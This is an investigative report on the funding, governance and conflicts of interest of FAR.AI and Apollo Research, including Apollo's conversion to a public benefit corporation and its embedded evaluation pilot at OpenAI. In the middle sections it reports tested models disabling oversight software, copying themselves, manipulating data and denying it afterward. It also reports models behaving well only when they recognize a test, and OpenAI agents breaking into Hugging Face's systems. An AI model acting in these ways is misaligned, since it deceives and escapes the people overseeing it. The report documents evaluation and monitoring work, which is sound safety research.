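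According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will model how people might misuse AI to help produce CBRN weapons, develop benchmarks for those scenarios and assess the most advanced models. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on LessWrong, puts the value of the lot at €1.8 million. FAR.AI has not published its share. An equal split among the three main partners would give it €600,000, before any payments to subcontractors such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

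This sum is small next to the September grant, but it comes from outside the effective altruism network. The AI Office is a public authority that bought a specific service through an open tender. The group that won the contract has closer ties to the effective altruism network. SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR.AI are all on SFF's list of grants for 2026.

The contract could also create a conflict of interest, because FAR.AI will help a regulator assess models from companies that may be its clients. FAR.AI has promised to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for AI developers. Its 2024 tax return has only a single figure for all earned revenue, so outsiders cannot judge from it how serious the conflict might be.

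### "AI security" and the grants of 2026

FAR.AI now calls itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit". By "adoption" it means getting AI companies and governments to use effective safety methods, for example by testing models before release and helping governments build technical skills. The new description may appeal to those clients, and it suits much of FAR.AI's earlier research, since the attack on KataGo was a search for weaknesses an opponent could exploit. Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo by hand, is now FAR.AI's head of technology for frontier safety. FAR.AI launched without an operations team, but it now has a chief operating officer, a head of finance and a chief growth officer.

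The latest grants on record come from the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which lists $7,000 from Tallinn for FAR.AI, plus up to $97,000 in matching money, and $771,000 from Moskovitz. SFF had been FAR.AI's main alternative to Moskovitz's fortune in 2023, but he accounted for 88% of the money it recommended for FAR.AI in 2026.

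## Apollo's change from sponsored charity to public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy increased its support for Apollo much more slowly than for FAR.AI. In May 2024, almost a year after its startup grant to Apollo, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. FAR.AI received about $19 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

This grant could not have funded Apollo for long. Apollo had grown from 7 full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, as Apollo Research (2024) reported on its first anniversary. The year before, it had budgeted $200,000 per person. At that rate, a team of 15 would cost $3 million a year, and the grant would have covered about nine months.

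By then Apollo had income from seven philanthropic sources in total and two commercial contracts. One contract was presumably with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that hired Apollo to develop tests for deception. Apollo had also worked with AI companies. It looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain models, and it advised a company it did not name on the deceptive alignment section of a safety policy.

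Apollo's leaders spent far more time on fundraising than they had expected. They could not make job offers quickly enough or match the pay that candidates wanted, and they lost some candidates to industry. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) named fundraising as the one challenge they had been unable to resolve. Apollo had, on average, kept enough money to operate for nine months, but it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year.

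### Testing models before release

Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to ask Apollo to test their models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The December 2024 assessment of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, drew the most press coverage at the time.

Apollo tested o1 for "in-context scheming", in which a model picks up a goal and learns that its developers want something else, both during the test. In a typical test, the researchers gave the model a goal and a computer task. While working, the model came across files that revealed the conflict. The researchers then checked whether it would switch off the software overseeing it, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, and whether it would later deny what it had done.

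They tried such tests on six leading models, and several schemed when strongly nudged to pursue their goal. Because of the nudging, the tests could not measure how often models would scheme in ordinary use. But Apollo concluded that companies could no longer defend their best models as incapable of scheming, and recommended that they monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of it.

Twelve of the 16 assessments were of OpenAI's models, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. OpenAI is therefore Apollo's main partner in this work, though not necessarily its main source of income. The two also do research together. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their work on a training method that reduced scheming in controlled tests but did not eliminate it.

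Apollo has published findings unfavorable to its partners. It found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its findings on OpenAI's models that year were milder. For example, it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk from scheming than the models it compared them with.

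Outsiders cannot easily tell how reassuring those verdicts are, because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave well only while being tested. Apollo found strong signs of such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had yet observed.

### What became of the interpretability team

Apollo's founders had predicted this problem in 2023, which is why they started a second team, under Lee Sharkey, to look inside models rather than only at their behaviour.

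The team made slow progress. It kept its work private for the first six months, in line with the founders' caution about publishing. Apollo later judged that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. The team also spent about nine months on a new framework and method for interpretability, which gave mostly negative results. Apollo admitted that it had moved to large models too early, before it was sure the method worked on very small ones.

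By December 2024 Sharkey's team was trying to split up a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sparse autoencoders, the tool he had studied at Conjecture, instead split up a network's activity, and they do not directly show how the network computes it. The team looked for the smallest set of simple subnetworks that would together describe what the whole network does. Early results on toy models were encouraging. In a separate project, the team tested simple deception detectors that use a model's internal activity, and found them useful as one layer of defence but too unreliable to use alone.

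Sharkey and his colleagues thought that most interpretability research followed the directions the big AI companies had chosen. They hoped to make Apollo the main centre for such research outside those companies, and were looking for a large funder. But in 2025 Sharkey left for Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. It is unclear whether Apollo failed to find the funder, lost interest in the research or lost the people who did it.

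Apollo had lost the part of its original plan that was meant to make up for the weakness of behavioural tests. Its founders had promised to say so publicly if their tools proved inadequate. Marius Hobbhahn did something close to that in September 2026, when he testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo is now trying to get around the problem by studying how models change during training, which requires much more access to AI companies.

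### Whether AI companies pay Apollo

Some AI companies have paid Apollo since at least 2024. In the *18-month update*, Apollo Research reported income from commercial contracts and said its clients included governments and leading AI companies. It did not say how much each paid.

It set out its policy a year later in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, until a better way of funding evaluators exists. The policy also has four restrictions:

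- Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the result.
- It does not take grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organization take no part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research.

A week earlier, OpenAI had described the same arrangement from the client's side in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It wrote that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI did not list who accepts, but Apollo very probably does, since its policy is to ask for payment.

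The second restriction is the strictest, since it would rule out an investment by OpenAI or Anthropic. It does not clearly cover donations from those companies' employees, such as the $300,000 that Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave Apollo through Manifund in 2023. The published norms also do not limit how much Apollo may earn from AI companies, whereas FAR.AI caps such income at 10% of its revenue. Apollo says it has published only some details of its policy, so it may have an internal limit.

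### From "within a year" to January 2026

Apollo's legal plans slipped repeatedly:

| When Apollo made the plan | What it planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | To leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in 6 to 12 months | It still had a fiscal sponsor in December 2024 |
| July 2023 | To become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year | It announced the change in January 2026 |
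| December 2024 | To leave its fiscal sponsor in the next quarter | It described itself as leaving in January 2026 |

Apollo formed the PBC about 18 months after the date it had given donors on Manifund. In the meantime, it had also prepared for the other option, becoming an independent nonprofit. The Apollo Research AI Foundation gained nonprofit status in the United States in late 2024, and Apollo expected independence from its sponsor to bring more freedom, lower costs and its own governance structure. Apollo seems to have meant to remain a charity for a while, though a charity can also own or work alongside a company.

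On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that it had discussed the possibility publicly since its launch and had been open about it with the foundations that supported it. Its longer launch post and its Manifund application confirm the first claim.

### How the conversion worked

A charity's owners cannot simply turn it into their own company, because a charity has no owners. Donors gave the money for a charitable purpose, and American law forbids a charity to hand its assets to private people for less than they are worth. A new company that wants those assets generally has to buy them. Apollo's conversion went roughly like this:

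1. The founders set up Apollo Research PBC as a new company, separate from the nonprofit.
2. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that it wanted to transfer.
3. The new company bought the intellectual property from the nonprofit at that price.
4. The nonprofit kept the proceeds, along with whatever charitable money it had left.
5. The company raised money from investors and created special seats on its board to protect its mission.

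Apollo did not disclose the valuation firm, the price or the exact property it bought, which presumably included the software Apollo had built to run its tests. An outside valuation is a safeguard, since without one the same people would have set the price as both buyer and seller. But research tools that few organizations have ever sold are hard to value. Apollo's staff, reputation and relationships with AI companies also accounted for much of its appeal to investors. Donations had helped build these, and a valuation of intellectual property might not include them.

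The nonprofit's future was still undecided at the time of Apollo's announcement. Apollo promised only to spend the remaining money on its charitable mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, or policy on the loss of control over AI. The new company works on all three subjects, so the promise would allow the nonprofit either to fund outside researchers or to buy research from the company, a choice that matters a good deal to the original donors.

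### What a mission director can block

Apollo's board started with three seats, the third of which is a "mission seat". If the board grows to six seats, the sixth will also be a mission seat. A mission director must be independent of the company and its funders, and has a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations, including the shareholders' interests. A mission director can therefore vote against a profitable deal solely because it would harm the mission.

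The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development. He had been one of Apollo's three official advisers since April 2024. His knowledge of the organization should help him spot a change of direction, but he also already had a relationship with its leaders when Apollo chose him. Apollo now lists him as a director, separately from its advisers.

Apollo has not described any veto for mission directors. If the board decides by simple majority, as is usual, Kokotajlo cannot block anything the other two directors agree on, and he has the deciding vote only when they disagree. On a board of four or five, his vote would count for even less. On a board of six, the two mission directors would need one of the other four to join them to stop a proposal.

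Apollo has not disclosed whether a mission director must consent to certain decisions, such as selling the company, changing its stated purpose or taking money from an AI company that it evaluates. It also has not disclosed who appoints mission directors or who can remove them. If shareholders could replace a mission director at will, the director would have much less protection against them than the title suggests. Apollo said in January that it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

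For now, Kokotajlo's main power is probably his reputation. If he resigned in protest, AI safety researchers and donors would notice, and Apollo depends on their trust. This constrains the company only if he finds out about a problem and is willing to make it public.

### The seed round

Apollo raised its first investment, a seed round, to pay for developing products. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round. The other investors were:

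- Juniper Ventures
- Macroscopic Ventures
- Common Metal
- SAIF
- Ocean Investment
- Progress Fund
- Srikar Varadaraj
- Sarah Meyohas
- Bryan Johnson.

Apollo said the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than it accepted, but it did not publish the amount raised, the company's valuation or the share that the investors received. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how much of Apollo's money now comes from investors or how much influence they have over it. Apollo said the investors "understand and support our mission", which was the condition its founders had set in 2023.

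### Watcher

The investors are paying for Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents that write code. Companies increasingly let these agents work on the company's software for long periods, with permission to change files and run commands. An agent might leak a password or do something nobody asked it to do. Watcher checks agents' actions, blocks or redirects those that look dangerous, and keeps a record for engineers to study later. Customers decide which actions to forbid.

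Apollo's monitoring team has a research group and a product group. The researchers develop better ways to detect problems, the product group builds them into Watcher, and both learn from what happens when customers use it. Apollo hopes that tools for catching today's careless agents will help to catch scheming ones later. This is the main reason to think the business could serve the mission as well as fund it. But customers will mostly pay to prevent the failures they already see, so Apollo's commercial work could easily diverge from its mission.

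Apollo claims on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or part of one) a month, and that its customers include fast-growing technology companies and multinationals. Apollo has not published Watcher's revenue, and the number of tokens is a poor guide to it because agents produce enormous amounts of text.

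If Watcher succeeds, Apollo could depend less on the companies whose models it tests, because losing a few evaluation contracts would matter less if it had many other customers. But Watcher could also create a new conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own systems for monitoring coding agents, and in 2026 Apollo ran pilots with both companies to look for weaknesses in those systems. Anthropic's system, like Watcher, decides whether to block an agent's next action, so Apollo was testing something close to a rival product, although the companies presumably knew this when they agreed to the pilots.

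Apollo has also spent more on staff and offices. In May 2026 it had three people in a new San Francisco office and planned to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It was about to open another office in Washington, where it expected to work with the US government on national security.

### Donations after the conversion

Apollo still takes donations. When it announced the conversion, it expected donors to keep paying for part of its policy work and some of its research. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $315,000 for Apollo Research PBC, with $9,000 to come from Jaan Tallinn and $306,000 from Dustin Moskovitz.

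Moskovitz accounted for 97% of the round's money for Apollo, compared with 88% of its money for FAR.AI. In 2023 Tallinn had given Apollo about $880,000. Apollo's two original sources of large donations have therefore nearly become one, at least in this round. The round's money for Apollo is also small for an organization of its size. At $200,000 per person, it would pay about one and a half salaries for a year.

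### Six evaluators inside OpenAI

Apollo's largest known project since the conversion is with OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under human control.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that this is too late, because an AI company may use a model internally for a long time before the public sees it. Its main example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

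Several companies responded to the incidents of that summer by promising outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so on 12 September, and two months later the company signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire and two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Transluce. OpenAI also acted under political pressure. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies.

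Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- that training did not give them a reason to undermine human control
- that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so
- that they have not tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using them
- that, if they did reason about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

OpenAI would need to support these claims to argue that a model is safe. Apollo's job is to look for evidence both for and against them. It can then report that a claim failed, or that it did not see enough to judge.

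#### What Apollo can see

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and training data, records of how models reasoned and what they were rewarded for during training, and access to versions of the models saved during training. These saved versions are especially useful because Apollo can compare a model before and after each stage of training to see which stage changed its behaviour.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is subject to considerable limits, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Apollo may study only the claims, models and periods both sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. Follow-up questions about confidential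 matters must also go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the project but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. Unlike employees, Apollo's team cannot read internal messages or talk freely with OpenAI staff. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz regards as the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

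One of the critics he quotes is Mikita Balesni, who was on Apollo's starting team in 2023 and later worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. In his last week there, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. By his account, nobody had a good answer. He has an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but he has also seen outside auditing from both the auditor's side and the company's.

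Apollo calls the pilot a first step. The agreement is clearly inadequate by the standard Apollo set in September, when it asked for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo may still have been right to accept it, since six people with partial access for four months can find out much more than a team that tests a finished model.

#### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and another on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, and it calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

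The rule for conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

These terms look better than those OpenAI had described a year earlier. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication, with no stated exception for unfavourable findings. Apollo can now tell readers when something is missing, but on the most sensitive points they may not see the evidence and will have to trust Apollo's judgement.

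#### Who pays for the pilot

Neither Apollo nor OpenAI seems to have disclosed who is paying. OpenAI is probably paying at least part, since it offers to pay all its assessors and Apollo normally asks for a market price. Six people working for four months at $200,000 a year each would cost about $400,000, which is more than the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Apollo in 2026. Apollo's actual costs are likely to be higher by now. If OpenAI isn't paying, the money must come from investors, other customers or other donors.

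Apollo will be able to describe the conditions of its work in its reports, and the fee is surely one of them. Publishing the fee would do Apollo little harm and would let readers judge how much Apollo depends on OpenAI.

### Should evaluators take money from the companies they test?

Apollo says it became a PBC partly because AI companies and others want far more of its research and testing than it could provide as a nonprofit. It also thinks that safety research and tools are drastically behind what advanced AI requires, and that catching up will take a much larger organization. Apollo expects safety to become a large market as AI spreads through the economy, and it wants to help shape that market early.

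Apollo's history supports part of this. It spent more than two years looking for large, steady donations, and lost good candidates because it could not pay them enough. But demand for testing is only a reason to charge for it, which a nonprofit can also do. Apollo had commercial contracts while it was still a sponsored charity, and FAR.AI sells tests and advice as a nonprofit. The stronger argument for the PBC is that venture investors would fund a product like Watcher and donors probably wouldn't.

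The main objection is that an evaluator should not depend on the companies it evaluates. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its outside assessors decline payment on principle. Apollo's founders accepted much of the argument in 2023, when they wrote about perverse incentives and hoped to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money.

Apollo and OpenAI both rule out payment that depends on the result, but a company can still pay the agreed fee for a harsh report and then hire a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that hopes for more work therefore has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be. Three-quarters of Apollo's published assessments are of OpenAI's models, so Apollo has more to lose from displeasing one company than an evaluator with many clients would.

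Apollo wants AI evaluation to develop as older industries did. In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, but the law requires large companies to have an audit, regulators inspect the auditors, and investors can sue them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI evaluators mostly work without such rules. Apollo's published norms don't bar it from selling Watcher to a company whose models it tests.

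Refusing the companies' money also has drawbacks. If donors pay for the tests instead, charitable money subsidizes some of the richest companies in the world. Donors also have interests of their own, and the field has few large donors. Alternatively, AI companies could pay into a common pool and an independent body could choose the evaluators, so that no evaluator would have to please a particular client. Apollo's policy leaves room for such an arrangement, since it describes direct payment as a temporary solution.

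A company can also influence an evaluator without paying it. When AVERI, an AI auditing organization, tested Google's Gemini, it used a technical arrangement that hid its questions from Google and the model from AVERI. Even so, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google received a confidential report and the public did not get a safety score for the model. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to test unreleased models, and usually its agreement on what to publish.

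Apollo would have depended on OpenAI for access as a charity too. OpenAI decides which models, records and employees Apollo's six researchers will see, and whether to invite them back after the four months. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would reduce this dependence more than any change in Apollo's legal form. Until there is such a law, Apollo has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, as well as the need for access it always had.

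## Who stands behind the newer funders and directors

FAR.AI and Apollo both have more funders than in 2023, but some of the newer ones depend on the same few fortunes as the old ones. Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that supports FAR.AI. Macroscopic Ventures, which invested in Apollo, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic alongside Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. A few sources are new, including a Norwegian risk management company that has put money into one of Apollo's investors.

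### FAR.AI's newer supporters

In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* named five principal supporters. Two of them, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported FAR.AI from the beginning under their current or earlier names. The other three were CSET, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant to CSET in January 2019. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by how much they have given, and only Open Philanthropy is in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more. It has therefore given CSET more than five times as much as any other donor. The next band includes Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, so CSET also has substantial other income.

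CSET does most of its research in-house, but it also pays outside technical teams through a programme described in its *Foundational Research Grants*. FAR.AI's money from CSET probably came through that programme, although CSET does not name FAR.AI among the grantees. Which of CSET's donors supplied the money is impossible to tell. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of both organisations, so if it cut its giving, FAR.AI could lose money both directly and through CSET.

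Schmidt Sciences has the best claim to be an independent source of funding. Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google and does not need money from Moskovitz or Tallinn for his philanthropy. He does have links to both men, though. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and both Moskovitz and Schmidt took part, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. In 2022 Tallinn also gave $389,000 to a science nonprofit through one of the Schmidts' charities, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's records. These links suggest only that the donors know each other and perhaps hear about the same projects.

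The AI Safety Fund has the most mixed backing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists eight contributors:

- four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- three philanthropies: Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation
- Jaan Tallinn.

Three of the eight had supported FAR.AI in other ways. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation had given it money directly, and Schmidt Sciences is one of its five principal supporters. The AI Safety Fund, another of the five, receives money from two of the others or their main donors, and has given between $200,000 and $500,000 to a fourth, CSET.

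### A grant that sits awkwardly with Apollo's rules

Apollo also received money from the AI Safety Fund. It and FAR.AI were among 11 groups that shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each, after the fund received over 100 proposals. FAR.AI's project was to measure the gap between language models' safeguards and the people trying to break them. Apollo's was to build "black box" monitors for scheming, which watch what an AI agent does without looking inside the model. Apollo now sells monitoring of coding agents, so AI companies may have helped pay for research behind its commercial product.

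Under the norms it published in November 2025, Apollo does not accept grants from organizations it evaluates. OpenAI and Anthropic are both clients, and both paid into the AI Safety Fund. Apollo could reasonably answer that a pooled fund is different, because no single company chooses the recipients and philanthropists contribute too. That answer was stronger when the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over, and the Forum's founding members are the four AI companies that paid into the fund. A pooled fund can protect evaluators from pressure by a client, but much less so if the clients' own association manages it.

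### Where Apollo's investors got their money

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round and is probably its largest new funder, since the lead investor usually puts in the most. Its money may also be the hardest to trace, because venture firms mainly invest money raised from others, such as endowments, companies and rich families, and seldom publish a full list of them. It is unclear who invests in 50Y, so there is no basis for counting its money as inside or outside the effective altruism network.

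More is known about Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in "AI assurance", meaning products that help people check and control AI systems. DNV, which sets standards for safety-critical industries, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund after working with the firm for six months. Apollo was one of that fund's first three investments. DNV invested because it expects a market for AI assurance in heavy industry, a quite different motive from a longtermist donor's. This investment is good evidence that Apollo can attract commercial capital, though DNV's share of the fund is unknown.

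Juniper's staff have closer ties to the older network. Its partners mentor at MATS, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*. One partner, Esben Kran, founded the research group Apart Research and the start-up accelerator Seldon Labs. SFF recommended that Tallinn grant Apart $294,000 in 2024 and Seldon $53,000 in 2025. DNV's money therefore reached Apollo through people who already knew the field and some of its donors.

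Macroscopic Ventures belongs much more firmly to that network. It is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and invests. It started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It later took its present name. It made around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Its concerns include conflict between AI systems, misuse of AI by fanatics and the welfare of AI systems. One of its past grantees, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has also received money from Tallinn and, in 2026, from Moskovitz.

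Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. It is unclear whether it still owns the shares, but if it does, an Apollo shareholder would profit from the success of Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests. Apollo's published norms rule out investment from a company it evaluates but do not clearly rule out investment from that company's shareholders. The same possible conflict of interest arises with the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz, and at FAR.AI also with Schmidt. None of this shows that anyone has tried to soften a finding, and Apollo published unfavourable results about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 after years of support from two early Anthropic investors.

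Apollo Research identified another investor only as "SAIF", initials that two organizations use. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund is a venture fund that Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, set up to back AI safety companies. The Safe AI Forum is a charity that organizes international talks on AI safety, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on its board. If the Forum owned part of Apollo, Gleave would help oversee one of Apollo's shareholders.

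The investor is almost certainly Ralston's fund, though this is an inference because Apollo did not spell out the name. The fund's whole business is buying shares in young safety companies, while the Forum is funded by grants and would have little reason to join a venture round.

### Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that Tallinn was the only funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. In its call for 2026 applications, the fund again named only Tallinn and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year. The main round alone far exceeded that, and more than half of its grants list Moskovitz alongside Tallinn.

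Adding up the published grants gives about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn. Tallinn has pledged roughly $9 million more in matching money, so Moskovitz supplied a little over half of the unconditional money. The two donors' choices differed sharply:

| Recipient in 2026 | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching money | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $7,000 | $97,000 | $771,000 |
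| Apollo | $9,000 | None | $306,000 |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | None |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | None | None |

METR is the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, and the AI Futures Project forecasts AI development. Tallinn offered METR up to $2.2 million and gave Apollo almost nothing. He may think less of Apollo's work than he once did, or believe that a company with venture investors needs donations less. The two donors could also have agreed to divide the applicants between them, in which case the small sums would be weak evidence of Tallinn's opinion of either group.

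Moskovitz's money now reaches FAR.AI in two ways, through Coefficient Giving's staff and through SFF's recommenders. If Coefficient Giving's staff lost interest in FAR.AI, SFF's recommenders might still support it, so the second route offers some protection against one group's mistakes. But FAR.AI could lose funding from both if Moskovitz decides to give less to AI safety or has less to give, except for the part of SFF's money that still comes from Tallinn.

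The same applies to SFF's money for Apollo, about 97% of which came from Moskovitz, though investors and customers have probably paid Apollo much more.

### Board seats and advisers

Gleave lists board seats at METR, the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI on his website. METR competes with Apollo for evaluation work and probably for staff, and in late 2026 both had agreements to examine OpenAI's models from within the company. The head of FAR.AI therefore helps govern Apollo's closest peer. There is no sign that this gives him influence over Apollo, but it might be awkward for FAR.AI to take sides between Apollo and METR.

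His tie to the Safe AI Forum also involved money. In 2024 SFF recommended $580,000 from Tallinn for the Forum and named FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity. FAR.AI was evidently the Forum's fiscal sponsor, which probably explains why a "fiscally sponsored project director" was among its best-paid employees that year. This money should not count as support for FAR.AI's own work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the mission director on Apollo's board, is also connected to FAR.AI's early funding. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he was one of its six recommenders in the first half of 2023. FAR.AI received $3.09 million in that round, its largest support from Tallinn. SFF did not publish the recommenders' individual scores, so it is unclear whether Kokotajlo argued for FAR.AI, against it or neither. Apollo was not among the recipients in that round.

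Kokotajlo also runs the AI Futures Project. SFF has recommended more than $3.3 million for it from Tallinn since 2024, plus $500,000 in matching money. A mission director must be independent of Apollo's funders. Kokotajlo doesn't work for any of the known ones, but his organization relies heavily on Tallinn, one of Apollo's two main early donors. The conflict is milder than it would have been in 2023, because Tallinn now gives Apollo little. It would matter more if Tallinn became a large donor or an investor again.

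Apollo Research's "About" page lists Owain Evans, David Duvenaud and Yan-David Erlich as the company's three current advisers. Evans has the clearest connection to Apollo's origins because he mentored Mikita Balesni at MATS. Advisers have no vote on the board, so these ties are better evidence of whom Apollo's leaders trust than of who controls the company.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside critic who argued that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gave its evaluators too little access, was a recommender in SFF's 2025 round. Tallinn had given him $200,000 with no conditions the year before. His criticism shows that people who share donors can disagree in public, though he had no obvious financial reason to go easy on Apollo.

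### Three tests of independence

Whether a group belongs to the effective altruism network depends on the criteria used. One can fairly easily check who funds the group, where its leaders came from and how it describes itself.

| | Source of money | Origin of leaders | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI at founding | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn made all of its published grants | Mainly Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI; Gleave had managed an EA fund | A fund to help alignment researchers, announced on the EA Forum |
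| FAR.AI now | Probably at least 82% of its 2025 commitments came from Coefficient Giving | Gleave, with managers from business | An AI security nonprofit |
| Apollo at founding | 83% to 89% came from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn by the end of 2023 | Mainly MATS, AI Safety Camp and Conjecture | A group that tests AI for deception, announced on the EA Forum and LessWrong |
| Apollo now | Investors, customers and donors, in undisclosed proportions | Hobbhahn and Chris Akin, with Kokotajlo on the board | A company working to secure advanced AI |

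Funding is the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, because a funder that supplies most of an organization's income can close it down by withdrawing the money. A leader's past is weaker evidence, since people change their minds and hire colleagues with different backgrounds. Self-description is the weakest, because an organization can easily change how it describes itself.

Neither FAR.AI's funding announcement nor Apollo's account of its history mentions effective altruism (EA), and neither does the short biography on Gleave's website. After the collapse of FTX, whose founders had been major EA donors, any group that wanted to work with governments and companies had good reason to avoid the label. These omissions don't mean that either group has rejected EA's ideas, and both still work on the problem that EA donors first paid them to study.

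The founders' early careers are clearer evidence of their views. Gleave's two years at the Long-Term Future Fund showed a much stronger commitment to the movement than Dan Braun's mention of its ideas on an early CV. But Gleave may think differently now, and Braun's views may not have represented Apollo's.

### Are they still part of the network?

The main evidence that both groups remain in the network is their funding from Moskovitz, the main source of FAR.AI's money and of SFF's latest support for Apollo. FAR.AI has also become part of the system that supports it, because it passes Open Philanthropy's money on to other researchers. Apollo's investors include Macroscopic, and its only known mission director leads a group that Tallinn funds. In many of these decisions, people on both sides come from the same few programmes and donors.

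The counterargument is that the network no longer determines what the groups can do. Apollo sells Watcher to companies that care whether it works and presumably don't care whether its makers are longtermists. OpenAI has given Apollo access to training data, and FAR.AI has won a contract from the European Union. Both groups have received money from the AI Safety Fund and hired managers from business.

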